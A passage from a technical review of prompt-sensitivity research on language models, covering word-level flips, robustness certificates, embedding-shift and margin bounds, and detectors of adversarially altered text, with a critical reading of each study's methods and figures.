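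Pandey and colleagues tested the method on about 35,000 airline tweets from CheckList, treating 8,498 words as arms. As hoped, "Newark" scored 0.04 and "exceptional" scored 0.62, but a meaningless username scored 0.93. Of the 104 words that scored above 0.9, about 83 could flip the model's response to at least one sentence in a separate test set. The substitutes only have to fit the context and can change a sentence's meaning, so a high score can reflect either an unwanted flip or a correct response to the new meaning.

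The study also claims that sensitivity can stand in for accuracy when correct labels are missing. It tested this by comparing the distribution of word sensitivities in each language with the distribution in English. The more the two differed, the lower the classifier's accuracy tended to be. The correlation was −0.75 for hate speech in eight languages and −0.91 for a test of logical inference in five.

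With so few languages, these correlations are very uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.95 to −0.10 for hate speech and −0.99 to −0.14 for inference. The model that proposes substitutes may also be worse in some languages, which would change the sensitivities even if the classifier did not change. Still, a link between stability and accuracy is plausible. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with better average performance were also more stable when their style changed. Part of this link arises because accuracy limits the flip rate.

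The sensitive words were of limited help in attacking generative models. Pandey and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite film reviews so that GPT-3.5 itself would misclassify them. Naming the sensitive words raised the best success rate from 36.5% to 52.1%. The rate rose only from 60.2% to 61.7% on Llama-2-7B, and from 36.7% to 37.2% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Influential words in a generative model's prompt

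Jiang and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, avoid most of the cost of searching by reusing one response. The model first answers the full prompt. They then delete one prompt word at a time and compute how probable the same response would have been. For a response of m tokens s₁, …, sₘ, the average log probability is

L = (1/m) Σⱼ log P(sⱼ | prompt, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

The influence of word k is the size of the change in L when that word is missing:

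Δₖ = |L(without word k) − L(full prompt)|

A 30-word prompt needs 30 such evaluations and no new generations. A word counts as influential in the study if Δₖ is at least 0.1. For a 100-token response, this means the total log probability changes by at least 10, making that exact wording over 20,000 times more or less likely. The model may still give the same answer in different words.

Many influential words should affect the response, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. To find the ones that shouldn't, the researchers asked the same model whether its response depended on the word, and called the word inert if the model answered no. They tested four Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models classed between 9% and 68% of the influential prompt words as inert, depending on the model and the benchmark. These rates may be too high, because the researchers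 told the models in the question that common function words are almost always filler.

The researchers then suppress the most influential inert word and have the model answer again. The word stays in the prompt, but they set to zero the vectors through which later positions read it. For Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points:

| Suppressed word | Accuracy |
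|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Most influential inert word | 81.2% |
| Another inert word, at random | 75.6% |
| Least influential inert word | 74.5% |
| Most influential word of any kind | 44.2% |

As the last row shows, influence alone is a poor guide to unwanted flips because the most influential word is often one the model needs. Suppressing a random inert word produced over a third of the gain. The benefit was also smaller elsewhere, averaging 3.9 points over five benchmarks for this model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for the others.

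Some suppressed words, including "concise" and "sentences", came from the instructions that accompanied the questions. These words are not really inert, since weakening a request to be brief could improve accuracy simply by making the model reason for longer.

Most changes in wording did not change the answer. On the mathematics problems where the researchers suppressed a word, a judge model found a substantive change in the reasoning in 29.4% of cases. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. It went from wrong to right in 13.5% and from right to wrong in 4.6%, which leaves 4.9% where one wrong answer replaced another. A 23.0% flip rate is high for one word per question, but the search had picked that word for its influence. Trying more words would find more flips, so the worst-case rate must be at least as high.

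Random sampling caused about as much variation as suppressing different words. When the researchers suppressed each of the top five inert words separately, at least one of the five answers was right for 92.1% of the problems. With five ordinary samples from the unedited prompt, the figure was 90.8%. With ten attempts each, sampling did slightly better.

### Guarantees that no small edit causes a flip

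A certificate is a proof that no edit within a given distance changes the output. The usual distance for text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "Off" and "of" are 1 apart, and "max" and "min" are 2 apart. Swapping two neighbouring letters also counts as 2, because it replaces both. "Greatest" and "largest" are 5 apart, although they can mean the same thing.

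Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, base their certificate on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Let g(S) be the classifier's score for the correct label of text S minus its score for another label. If G is a Lipschitz constant for g, then for every text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

where d is the Levenshtein distance. After k character edits, the score gap is still at least g(S) − kG. The label therefore cannot change while this is positive. If the gap is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can flip the label, because a gap of at least 0.7 would remain. The program repeats the calculation for every other label and keeps the smallest safe distance. One pass through the classifier is enough.

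To find G, the researchers compute a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. In an ordinary classifier, the product is so large that the certificate is useless. On SST-2, normally trained classifiers were 86–89% accurate, but none of their correct labels could be certified against even one edit. The researchers therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1 but makes the classifier less accurate.

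The table shows one of the three training variants for each dataset. The third column comes from testing every text at distance 1, up to 85,686 for a single news item.

| Texts | Correct labels | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified at distance 1 | Certified at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
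| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

The certificate covers only 38.8% of the news items, although 62.1% withstand any single-character edit. But it takes about a hundredth of a second per item, while the exhaustive test takes 29 seconds. An attack called Charmer left 62.2% of the items correctly labelled, so it found nearly every item that a single edit could flip. A good search can therefore come close to the true worst case, at least for small classifiers and single-character edits.

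These tiny classifiers process text one character at a time and have a single convolutional layer, which detects patterns in windows of five or ten characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why the method does not extend to transformers, the design behind current language models. First, a tokenizer groups characters before the model processes them, and nobody has worked out a Lipschitz constant for that step. Second, transformers that process single characters avoid the tokenizer but do poorly on some classification tasks. Third, a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the formula has no value for G.

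Random deletion avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete random tokens from a text many times, classify each remainder and take the most common label. If the original and edited texts differ in one token, every deletion that removes this token leaves the same remainder. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion and 97% of the remainders get the right label. At most 10% of the remainders contain the changed token, so at least 87% must still get the right label after the edit. With a deletion rate q and an original share μ, replacing r tokens leaves a share of at least

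μ − 1 + qʳ

The researchers applied this to RoBERTa, a transformer classifier, and also let the deletion rate depend on the text's length. The guarantee holds only with high probability because it relies on 1,000 samples to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. It applies to the vote, not to the model's answer to the full text. Deletion certificates are still in use in late 2026, for example in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) instead presents the convolutional method as its approach for text.

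Both methods are harder to apply to generative models. Thousands of runs per prompt would take a lot of computation, and long free-form responses have no fixed set of labels to vote on. Removing most of the words from a review may leave it sounding positive, but it usually makes a mathematics problem unsolvable. Character distance is also a poor substitute for meaning. If a model's answer for the price of an item at "20% off $50" were certified at distance 1, the model would have to give the same answer for "20% of $50", so the certificate would guarantee that the model missed the change in meaning.

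## Why a shift in the model's embeddings should predict a flip

Comparing the model's internal vectors for the original and edited prompts takes less compute than generating responses to both. If an edit preserves the meaning but moves the vectors a long way, the test flags the pair as a likely flip. If an edit that should matter hardly moves the vectors, this could indicate that the response will wrongly stay the same. In both cases, a person or a judge model still has to decide whether the edit preserves the meaning, because the size of the shift does not show this.

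A shift in the model's embeddings could plausibly predict a flip because the model computes its next token from its hidden states, so a small change in them should usually have little effect on the token. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) turns this into a formula.

### From a shift to a change in probability

Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's hidden states at a given layer for the original and edited prompts. The embedding shift is ‖Δh‖, the length of the difference Δh = h₁ − h₀. Let log π(y | h) be the log probability that the next token is y if the remaining layers start from h. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, y is the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

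Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. The first-order Taylor expansion uses this to estimate the change in log probability:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

Each entry of the gradient ∇log π(y | h₀) is the rate at which the log probability changes when only the corresponding entry of h₀ increases. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in that entry of h₀ and adds up the results. The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the shift or faster.

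By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The change in log probability is therefore at most about

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

For example, if the gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and the shift is (2, 1), the estimated change is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gradient has length 0.5 and the shift has length 2.24, so the bound is 1.12. The gradient is fixed for a given original prompt, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the shift, which is the mathematical reason for treating a large shift as a warning.

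### Why distance is not enough

The bound assumes that the shift points in the worst possible direction. Suppose the gradient has length 0.05 and the shift has length 70. The log probability could then change by as much as 3.5. This is a factor of 33 in the probability, enough to lower a token from 60% to about 2%.

Now suppose the shift points in a random direction and the hidden state has 3,072 entries, as in Llama 3.2 3B. The actual change is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the shift. This cosine is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The typical change is then 3.5 × 0.018 = 0.06, which would move a 60% probability to about 56% or 64%.

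Real edits are unlikely to move the hidden state in either the worst direction or a random one. A misspelling might move it a long way in directions that don't affect later layers, while changing "greatest" to "smallest" might move it less, but almost directly toward a different answer. A detector that measures only distance would then wrongly rank the misspelling as more likely to change the answer.

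### The margin

A flip also depends on how close the runner-up was. Let a be the model's preferred answer and b the runner-up. The margin is

m = log π(a | h₀) − log π(b | h₀)

The edit flips the answer if it lowers this difference by more than m. Applying the same expansion to the margin gives the condition

−∇m · Δh > m

To a first approximation, a flip is only possible if ‖∇m‖ · ‖Δh‖ is larger than m, so a shift shorter than m / ‖∇m‖ cannot cause one.

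Suppose the margin's gradient also has length 0.05 and the shift again has length 70. The margin can then fall by at most 3.5. If the top two answers have probabilities of 90% and 1%, the margin is 4.5 and the shift can't flip the answer. If they have 60% and 30%, the margin is 0.69, and a flip requires a cosine of −0.2 or lower between the shift and the gradient, which practically never happens by chance in 3,072 dimensions. If they have 50% and 45%, the margin is 0.11, and even a random shift would flip the answer about one time in 20.

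The margin was small in the first section's example, where "and" was deleted. The log probability of "complete" was only 0.17 above that of "significant", and the deletion lowered it by 0.53. The same change would not have caused a flip if "complete" had been twice as likely as "significant". In the study of edited French texts, most flips from right to wrong occurred where the margin was smallest, which also fits the margin condition.

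These conditions are estimates because they use the slope at a single point. A guarantee needs a limit on the slope everywhere, which is what the Lipschitz constant provided in the certificates for character edits. Here the distance is between hidden states instead of texts. If F computes the answers' scores from a hidden state, L is a Lipschitz constant when

‖F(h₁) − F(h₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

for every possible pair of hidden states. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proved that a network's prediction cannot change if its input moves by less than M / (√2 · L), where M is the gap between the two highest scores. The √2 is there because a change closes the gap fastest when it lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount.

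An answer ranked below the runner-up can be the one most likely to take over. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives each rival answer its own constant, divides the lead over each rival by that rival's constant, and takes the smallest result. A lead of 2 over a rival with a constant of 1 is safe up to a shift of 2, but a lead of 3 over a rival with a constant of 6 is safe only up to a shift of 0.5.

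*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that a large margin gives no information about robustness unless the network also has a known and small Lipschitz constant. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, verification methods can certify only small distances for models trained in the standard way, so the margin condition is unlikely to give a useful guarantee for an ordinary language model.

### What Liu and Chu measured

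Liu and Chu tested 11 small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with at most 4 billion parameters each. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and put every question into 12 templates with different instructions and layouts. Most of their results are therefore about rewording the text around a question, not one-word edits.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the shift between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to offset the larger shift, so the bound rose. The bound also tended to rise across the layers of the other models, 11 in all.

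Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers moved images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and push equivalent prompts apart. However, they scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, and they cannot have done the same for the prompts, because the prompt distances exceed 2, the maximum for vectors of length 1. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, since each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Longer vectors are further apart even when the angle between them is the same. For example, two vectors of length 145 that are 70 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Some of the growth in distance may therefore reflect longer vectors rather than a growing difference between the prompts.

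The tests closest to one-word edits changed one, two or three places in the prompt. In most cases, keyboard typos caused the largest shifts, followed by formatting changes such as an extra space or a changed capital letter, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking up tokens, and conclude that typos are the most likely of the three to change a model's output. But these tests measured only the shift, not the answers. In *FLUKE*, however, synonyms changed slightly more of GPT-5's results than misspellings did on all three tasks, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

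Liu and Chu also replaced one word of the template with a synonym, in either its first or its second half. Replacing a word in the second half caused the larger shift in all three Pythia models, but replacing one in the first half did in Qwen1.5-4B. In the main text, they report that changes in word order cause larger shifts than synonyms, but this contradicts an appendix, where synonyms cause the larger shifts "in all cases".

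#### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to the other

To test whether the shift causes the change in output, Liu and Chu ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the later layers continue. They then compared the result with the model's normal output for the second prompt. These are the results for Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions:

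| Layer where they copied the hidden state | Average difference in log probability | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in every model and on every benchmark, and it shrank more at deeper layers. This is partly by construction, because copying the other prompt's hidden state also copies the information that leads to the other prompt's output. Replacing the hidden states at every position would have made the rest of the two runs identical and the difference 0. The remaining difference presumably comes from positions where the hidden states weren't replaced.

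The experiment also removes the distance and the direction of the shift together, so it does not show that distance is what matters. A better test would move the hidden state by the same distance in several directions and compare the effects.

#### Does a larger bound mean more flips?

Liu and Chu averaged the bound over all layers of each model and report that this average correlates strongly with the model's PromptSensiScore, which measures how often rewording a question changes whether the answer is right. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound had a higher PromptSensiScore.

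Each family contains only two or three models. The Llama 3.2 family has two, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit shows only which way the line slopes. More importantly, the comparison is between models, not between prompts. One model may have both larger shifts and more flips than another because it is smaller or less accurate, even if the edits that cause its largest shifts are no more likely to cause flips than its other edits.

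Another of Liu and Chu's results suggests that the bound poorly predicts the actual change. When they tracked the probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher but the log probability changed much less. They attribute this to the model giving digits a very low probability with either prompt.

The log probability of the right answer can also change without a flip. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option, which probably affects how likely the model is to write a letter at all. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D all fall by the same factor, the log probability of the right answer changes but the margin stays the same.

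### Large shifts and the linear approximation

The Taylor expansion is reliable only for small shifts, and a shift of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu justify using the expansion by saying that the two prompts are close in meaning, but their own measurements show that prompts with the same meaning can have distant hidden states. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms. Because the approximation drops the higher-order terms, the actual change can exceed the "upper bound".

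A model with only two possible answers shows how large the error can be. Suppose the preferred answer leads by a margin of 5 in log probability, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. The slope of its log probability with respect to the margin is only 0.0067. If an edit lowers the margin by 10, the linear estimate is that the answer's log probability falls by 0.067, which lowers its probability by about 7%. In fact, the margin is now −5, and the answer's log probability has fallen by 5, which leaves it with a probability of 0.7%. The linear estimate misses the flip because log probability barely changes with the margin where the model is confident.

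At the last layer, tracking the margin avoids this problem. The model computes each token's score as zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token, called its output vector. The margin between tokens a and b then changes by exactly

(wₐ − w_b) · Δh

without any approximation. In earlier layers the margin is not linear either, because the rest of the network still has to process the hidden state.

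A one-word edit also replaces one token with another, and the embeddings near a token may not form a regular, smooth structure. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) tested for this structure and found that it is often missing in several open models. The paper concludes that if only one of two equivalent prompts contains a token from an irregular region, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. If so, an embedding shift of the same size could be harmless near one token and risky near another.

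For multiple-choice questions, there is little reason to use the shift. Once the model has computed the last layer's hidden states for both prompts, one more step produces the answer probabilities, and comparing those shows directly whether the top answer has changed. An internal signal would be more useful for code or long explanations, where a flip may appear hundreds of tokens into the response. But Liu and Chu's derivation covers only the next token, and they leave longer responses to future work.

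### The Token Constraint Bound

The margin can also be used without an edited prompt, to find prompts that are fragile. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ask how far the final hidden state can move before the prediction changes substantially. Their measure, the Token Constraint Bound (TCB), appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 under the title *How Stable is the Next Token?* Its formula is

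TCB = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its output vector, and μ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. The square root measures how steeply the probabilities, taken together, respond to the hidden state. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable distance between the old and new lists of probabilities. A high TCB means that the hidden state can move a long way before that distance exceeds ε, again to a first approximation.

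Liu and colleagues describe the measure, TCB, as the distance the hidden state can move before the top token changes, but the formula limits the change in the whole list of probabilities to ε. If two tokens' probabilities change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top token flips, although the distance between the two lists is only 0.028. They set ε to 1, which allows far larger changes. Ruling out a flip would require ε to be below (p₁ − p₂)/√2, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. They consider the exact value unimportant because they only compare TCB values with one another.

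These comparisons can be misleading too. Suppose two tokens have output vectors that are 1 apart. TCB is 2.8 if each has a probability of 50% and 71 if one has 99%, so the more confident prediction correctly looks more stable. But if the model spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 tokens whose output vectors are all 1 away from the average, TCB is 100. This prediction looks even more stable because no single probability can change much, although almost any movement would change which token is most likely.

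The experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, show the same pattern. Over 309 varied prompts, TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability and of −0.40 with the margin, so prompts with a high TCB tended to have a small margin. But over 360 prompts that produced confident predictions, the correlation with the margin was +0.62. TCB may help rank confident predictions, but ranking a mixed set of prompts by TCB would probably place many of the least confident predictions among the most stable.

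A more direct measure uses the output vectors of the preferred token a and each rival b. The shortest movement of the final hidden state that makes any rival overtake a is

the smallest value of (zₐ − z_b) / ‖wₐ − w_b‖ over all rivals b

The calculation is exact because the scores are linear in the final hidden state. If a rival is 2 points behind and its output vector is 0.5 away from wₐ, the hidden state must move at least 4 before the rival can overtake. The calculation does not give the distance or direction that a typical edit moves the hidden state.

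Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise both accuracy and TCB, then tested them with paraphrases, synonyms and other small changes. On knowledge questions the model had answered unreliably, worst-case accuracy rose from 15% to 30%. But ordinary accuracy also rose, from 40% to 70%, and the average margin rose from 1.5 to 4.0, so the worst-case improvement may have little to do with TCB. Liu and colleagues describe these figures as illustrative of the trends they observed.

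A stable prediction can also be wrong. One arithmetic problem asks how many branches Felix trimmed per tree if he earned $60 at $0.25 a branch and trimmed 12 trees. When the researchers added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while TCB rose from 8 to 47. The researchers measured TCB after the model had written out its reasoning, just before the final number. By then the wrong answer was probably settled, so a useful warning would have to come from the prompt or the first steps of the reasoning.

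### How a shift carries through a chain of reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, try to extend the analysis to chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation. At step k, the model combines the previous hidden state hₖ₋₁ with the input x:

hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x)

The first step starts from a hidden state of 0. Their main assumption is that f has two Lipschitz constants, γ for the hidden state and C for the input:

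‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

Let D be the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited inputs, and Eₖ the resulting distance between the hidden states after step k. The assumption gives

Eₖ ≤ γEₖ₋₁ + C · D

At each step, the model carries over a fraction γ of the earlier difference and adds a new difference because it reads the edited input again. If γ is below 1, repeating this for K steps gives

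E_K ≤ [ A · γᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ] · D

where A is the largest possible ratio of E₁ to D. As K grows, the limit approaches C · D/(1 − γ). If the answer can tolerate a difference of up to R in the hidden state, the reasoning is safe for input shifts of up to R(1 − γ)/C. A longer chain of thought therefore cannot remove the effect of an edit completely.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more steps reduce the effect, but this does not follow from their formula. The bound falls with K only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). Both chains start from a hidden state of 0, so the difference after the first step is at most C · D, and A cannot be larger than C. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the bound rises with every step, from 1.5D after one step to 1.75D after two and 1.875D after three, and it approaches 2D.

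Their experiments do suggest that longer reasoning helps up to a point. They told four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use between 1 and 16 steps, and the consistency of the answers rose with the number of steps, then levelled off. This agrees with the greater stability of gpt-4.1 when it reasoned step by step, but needs a different explanation. For example, longer reasoning may give the model more chances to correct a mistake.

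Wang and colleagues' study offers more direct evidence for the embedding proposal than Liu and Chu's comparison of models, because it compares individual questions. For each question, they measured how far apart the embeddings of 11 to 29 different prompts were and how much the answers varied. The correlation was 0.62, but it was calculated across all the models and benchmarks together, and some models are much more consistent than others. On competition mathematics, answer variation averaged 0.48 for Llama 2 7B and 0.10 for Qwen3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models' embeddings also differ in scale, part of the correlation comes from differences between models. The prompts were also complete rewrites from automatic optimizers, so they may differ in quality as well as in distance.

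The assumption that γ is below 1 is also hard to check. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating the bound as an exact equation and fitting it to their data, which gave values from 0.01 to 0.90. For Qwen3 8B, the estimate was 0.75 on mathematics but 0.02 on graduate-level science questions, although in the theory γ is a fixed property of the model.

The assumption that f is smooth is probably the weakest part of the theory. When a model writes out its reasoning, each step ends with the choice of a token, and a tiny change in the hidden state can change that choice. At temperature 0, two nearly identical hidden states on either side of a tie produce different tokens, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers that step. The next step then starts from different text, and the difference between the two chains can suddenly become much larger than γ and C allow.

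## How well embedding signals detect flips in experiments

Measuring an embedding shift requires both the original and the edited prompt, but the original is not always available. A spam filter, for example, receives only the altered message. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, checks a single text for signs of tampering. It hides one word at a time and measures how far the classifier's internal vector moves.

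### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

The method has four steps:

1. Rank the words by how strongly the classifier's prediction depends on them. The most successful ranking uses the length of the gradient at each word's token embeddings.
2. Replace each of the top 20 words, one at a time, with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the text's averaged final-layer vector before and after each replacement.
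4. Give the importance and the distance of each word, in the original word order, to a small neural network that has learned to tell attacked texts from untouched ones.

In the example "The film was severely awful", the attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "awful" in the original moves the vector by 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the attacked version moves it by 0.028. Masking "film" or "severely" moves it by only 0.010 to 0.012. The 0.014 and 0.028 are identical to the whole study's averages for untouched and attacked texts, so the example is probably illustrative rather than measured.

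Tuck and Verma tested 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. The table averages their accuracies over datasets and classifiers. The last column shows results for a rival detector that measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around the text.

| Attack | GPS | GPS with randomly chosen words | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word swaps) | 83% | 71% | 85% |
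| TextFooler (word swaps) | 89% | 78% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 93% | 83% | 85% |

Average accuracy was over 85%, as the study's summary states, but the lowest result was 76%, for BERT-Attack on long film reviews. Masking five words instead of 50 kept 98% of the performance, so the method can run with few passes through the classifier.

GPS also worked fairly well on material that differed from its training data. Tuck and Verma measured this with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector trained on restaurant and business reviews scored 0.88 both on those and on film reviews. Moving a detector from one classifier to the other lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.83 in one direction and raised it from 0.85 to 0.88 in the other. The clear failure was a detector trained only on misspellings, whose F1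 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on BERT-Attack's word swaps.

Tuck and Verma attribute these results to the altered words, which they expect to be unusually unstable. This explanation is less certain than the results themselves, because masking random words worked almost as well as masking important ones. The distance was 1.88 times as large for attacked texts as for untouched ones when random words were masked, and 1.93 times as large when important words were masked. The whole text therefore seems to become more sensitive, not just the altered word. Still, the detector's accuracy fell by about 11 points without information about which words were important.

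A more serious problem for detecting flips is that Tuck and Verma discarded every failed attack, so the test contained no altered texts that kept their correct label. Attacks often leave odd words behind, so GPS may be detecting odd wording rather than an unstable prediction. If so, it would also flag harmless edits. GPS therefore detects tampering, but these results don't show how well it would separate edits that cause flips from edits that don't.

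Both classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, also differ a lot from chat models. They read the whole text in both directions and output a label. Most generative models have no mask token, and their answers can depend on tokens they generate long after the prompt ends.

### A fragility score without any edits

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, score how fragile each input is without editing it. They compare the input with similar inputs from the same dataset. For two inputs p and q, let d_X be the distance between their vectors at the model's first layer and d_Y the distance at its last layer, both measured through a network that links similar texts. The ratio is

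γ(p, q) = d_Y(p, q) / d_X(p, q)

and the score of p is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. If the model keeps distances unchanged, γ is 1 and the score is 2. If it doubles them, the score is 8 + 1/8 = 8.125, and if it halves them, the score is the same.

A high γ means similar inputs end up far apart, which could lead to unwanted flips. A low γ means different inputs end up close together, which could lead to missed changes. SALMAN is one of the few methods to account for both, but because it adds the two together, a high score does not show which error to expect.

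Cheng and colleagues applied the score to models from BERT to Llama 3 8B. They used it to choose which texts to attack first and which to emphasize in further training, and reported gains in both. These uses require only a rough ranking of inputs. Searching for the word responsible for a flip requires ranking the edits to a single prompt, which the score cannot do.

### Predicting insecure code before the model writes it

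Sternfeld and colleagues ran a test closer to the proposal, using generative models and mostly one-word edits. Their tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark that pairs each programming task with a test of whether the code works and a test for one particular security flaw. They tested three coding models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on 108 combinations of task and programming language.

Edits near the middle of the prompt were the most harmful. At most positions, only a few of the 18 edits to a token changed the code's security, so the effect depended on the exact letter or replacement. At a few positions, more than 70% of the edits changed it. In one prompt, these positions were the sample inputs and outputs, and editing them made Qwen3-Coder drop a loop that checked each character of the user's input.

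The researchers then tested whether a flip can be predicted from the model's hidden state before it writes any code. They took the hidden state at the last token of each edited prompt, from one layer, and trained a probe to predict whether the code would be both working and secure. Each probe covered edits to a single prompt in one language and one model, so the outcome for the original prompt is fixed, and predicting the outcome after an edit amounts to predicting whether it flips.

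They report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The average was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied with the type of flaw:

| Flaw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.83 |
| SQL injection | 0.78 |
| Unsafe paths in a tar archive | 0.75 |
| **Average of nine flaws in handling input** | **0.75** |
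| Predictable salt for a password | 0.70 |
| Missing check of a signature | 0.59 |
| **Average of nine flaws from unsafe settings** | **0.67** |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model commits early to a function's overall shape, including whether it checks the input, but picks a setting such as an encryption algorithm only when it reaches that line. The hidden state at the end of the prompt would then contain more information about the first kind of decision. This is plausible, and probes that read the hidden states during generation could test it. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the flaws by hand and seem to have done so after seeing the scores, which makes the p-value too low.

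An AUC of 0.75 may also overstate how useful such a probe would be. The researchers held back a random fifth of the edits for testing, so a probe could be trained on some edits to a token and tested on other edits to the same token. It could then score well partly by detecting which part of the prompt had changed. The researchers also trained probes only for prompts where at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome, which excludes prompts where flips are rare.

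The study uses a probe on the hidden state of the edited prompt and shows that this state contains some information about the coming flip. It does not test embedding shift, the distance the hidden state moves after the edit, and that distance may not capture the same information.

### Comparing flipped and stable answers layer by layer

Han and colleagues measured how far apart two versions of a prompt were inside the model. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. They changed the characters' names in half the pairs and the format of the numbers in the other half. Right answers became wrong in 45% of the pairs for Mistral, 34% for Llama 3 and 29% for Qwen2.5. These rates are very high, and some of the flips after number edits may only be changes of format.

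To compare the layers, they used the logit lens, which computes token probabilities from an earlier layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities for the two versions of the problem. In Mistral, the divergence was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last of the 32 layers.

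The ratio at the last layer is much less impressive than it looks, because the logit lens there gives the model's actual output, which the researchers measured at the position of the answer. That output should differ when the answer flips. Only the earlier layers can give a warning, and the difference there was small.

The first layer at which the two versions had different top tokens came about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in stable ones. A second measure, the Cascading Amplification Index, is the share of the layers after that point at which the divergence increases. For example, if the divergence is 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 from the first differing layer onwards, it rises in three of four steps, so the index is 0.75.

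| Model | Index, flipped pairs | Index, stable pairs | AUC of the index | AUC of the first differing layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the differences between flipped and stable pairs were statistically significant, but with hundreds of pairs even a small difference can be significant. The AUCs show that neither measure is much use for deciding whether a particular answer has flipped. One reason may be that the index counts a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

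Han and colleagues also copied hidden states from the original problem into the run on the edited one, at the positions where the two differed. Copying at a suitable layer restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases for Llama 3, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen2.5. A detector that relies on a particular layer might therefore work for one model and fail for another of the same size.

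### Combining the shift with the margin

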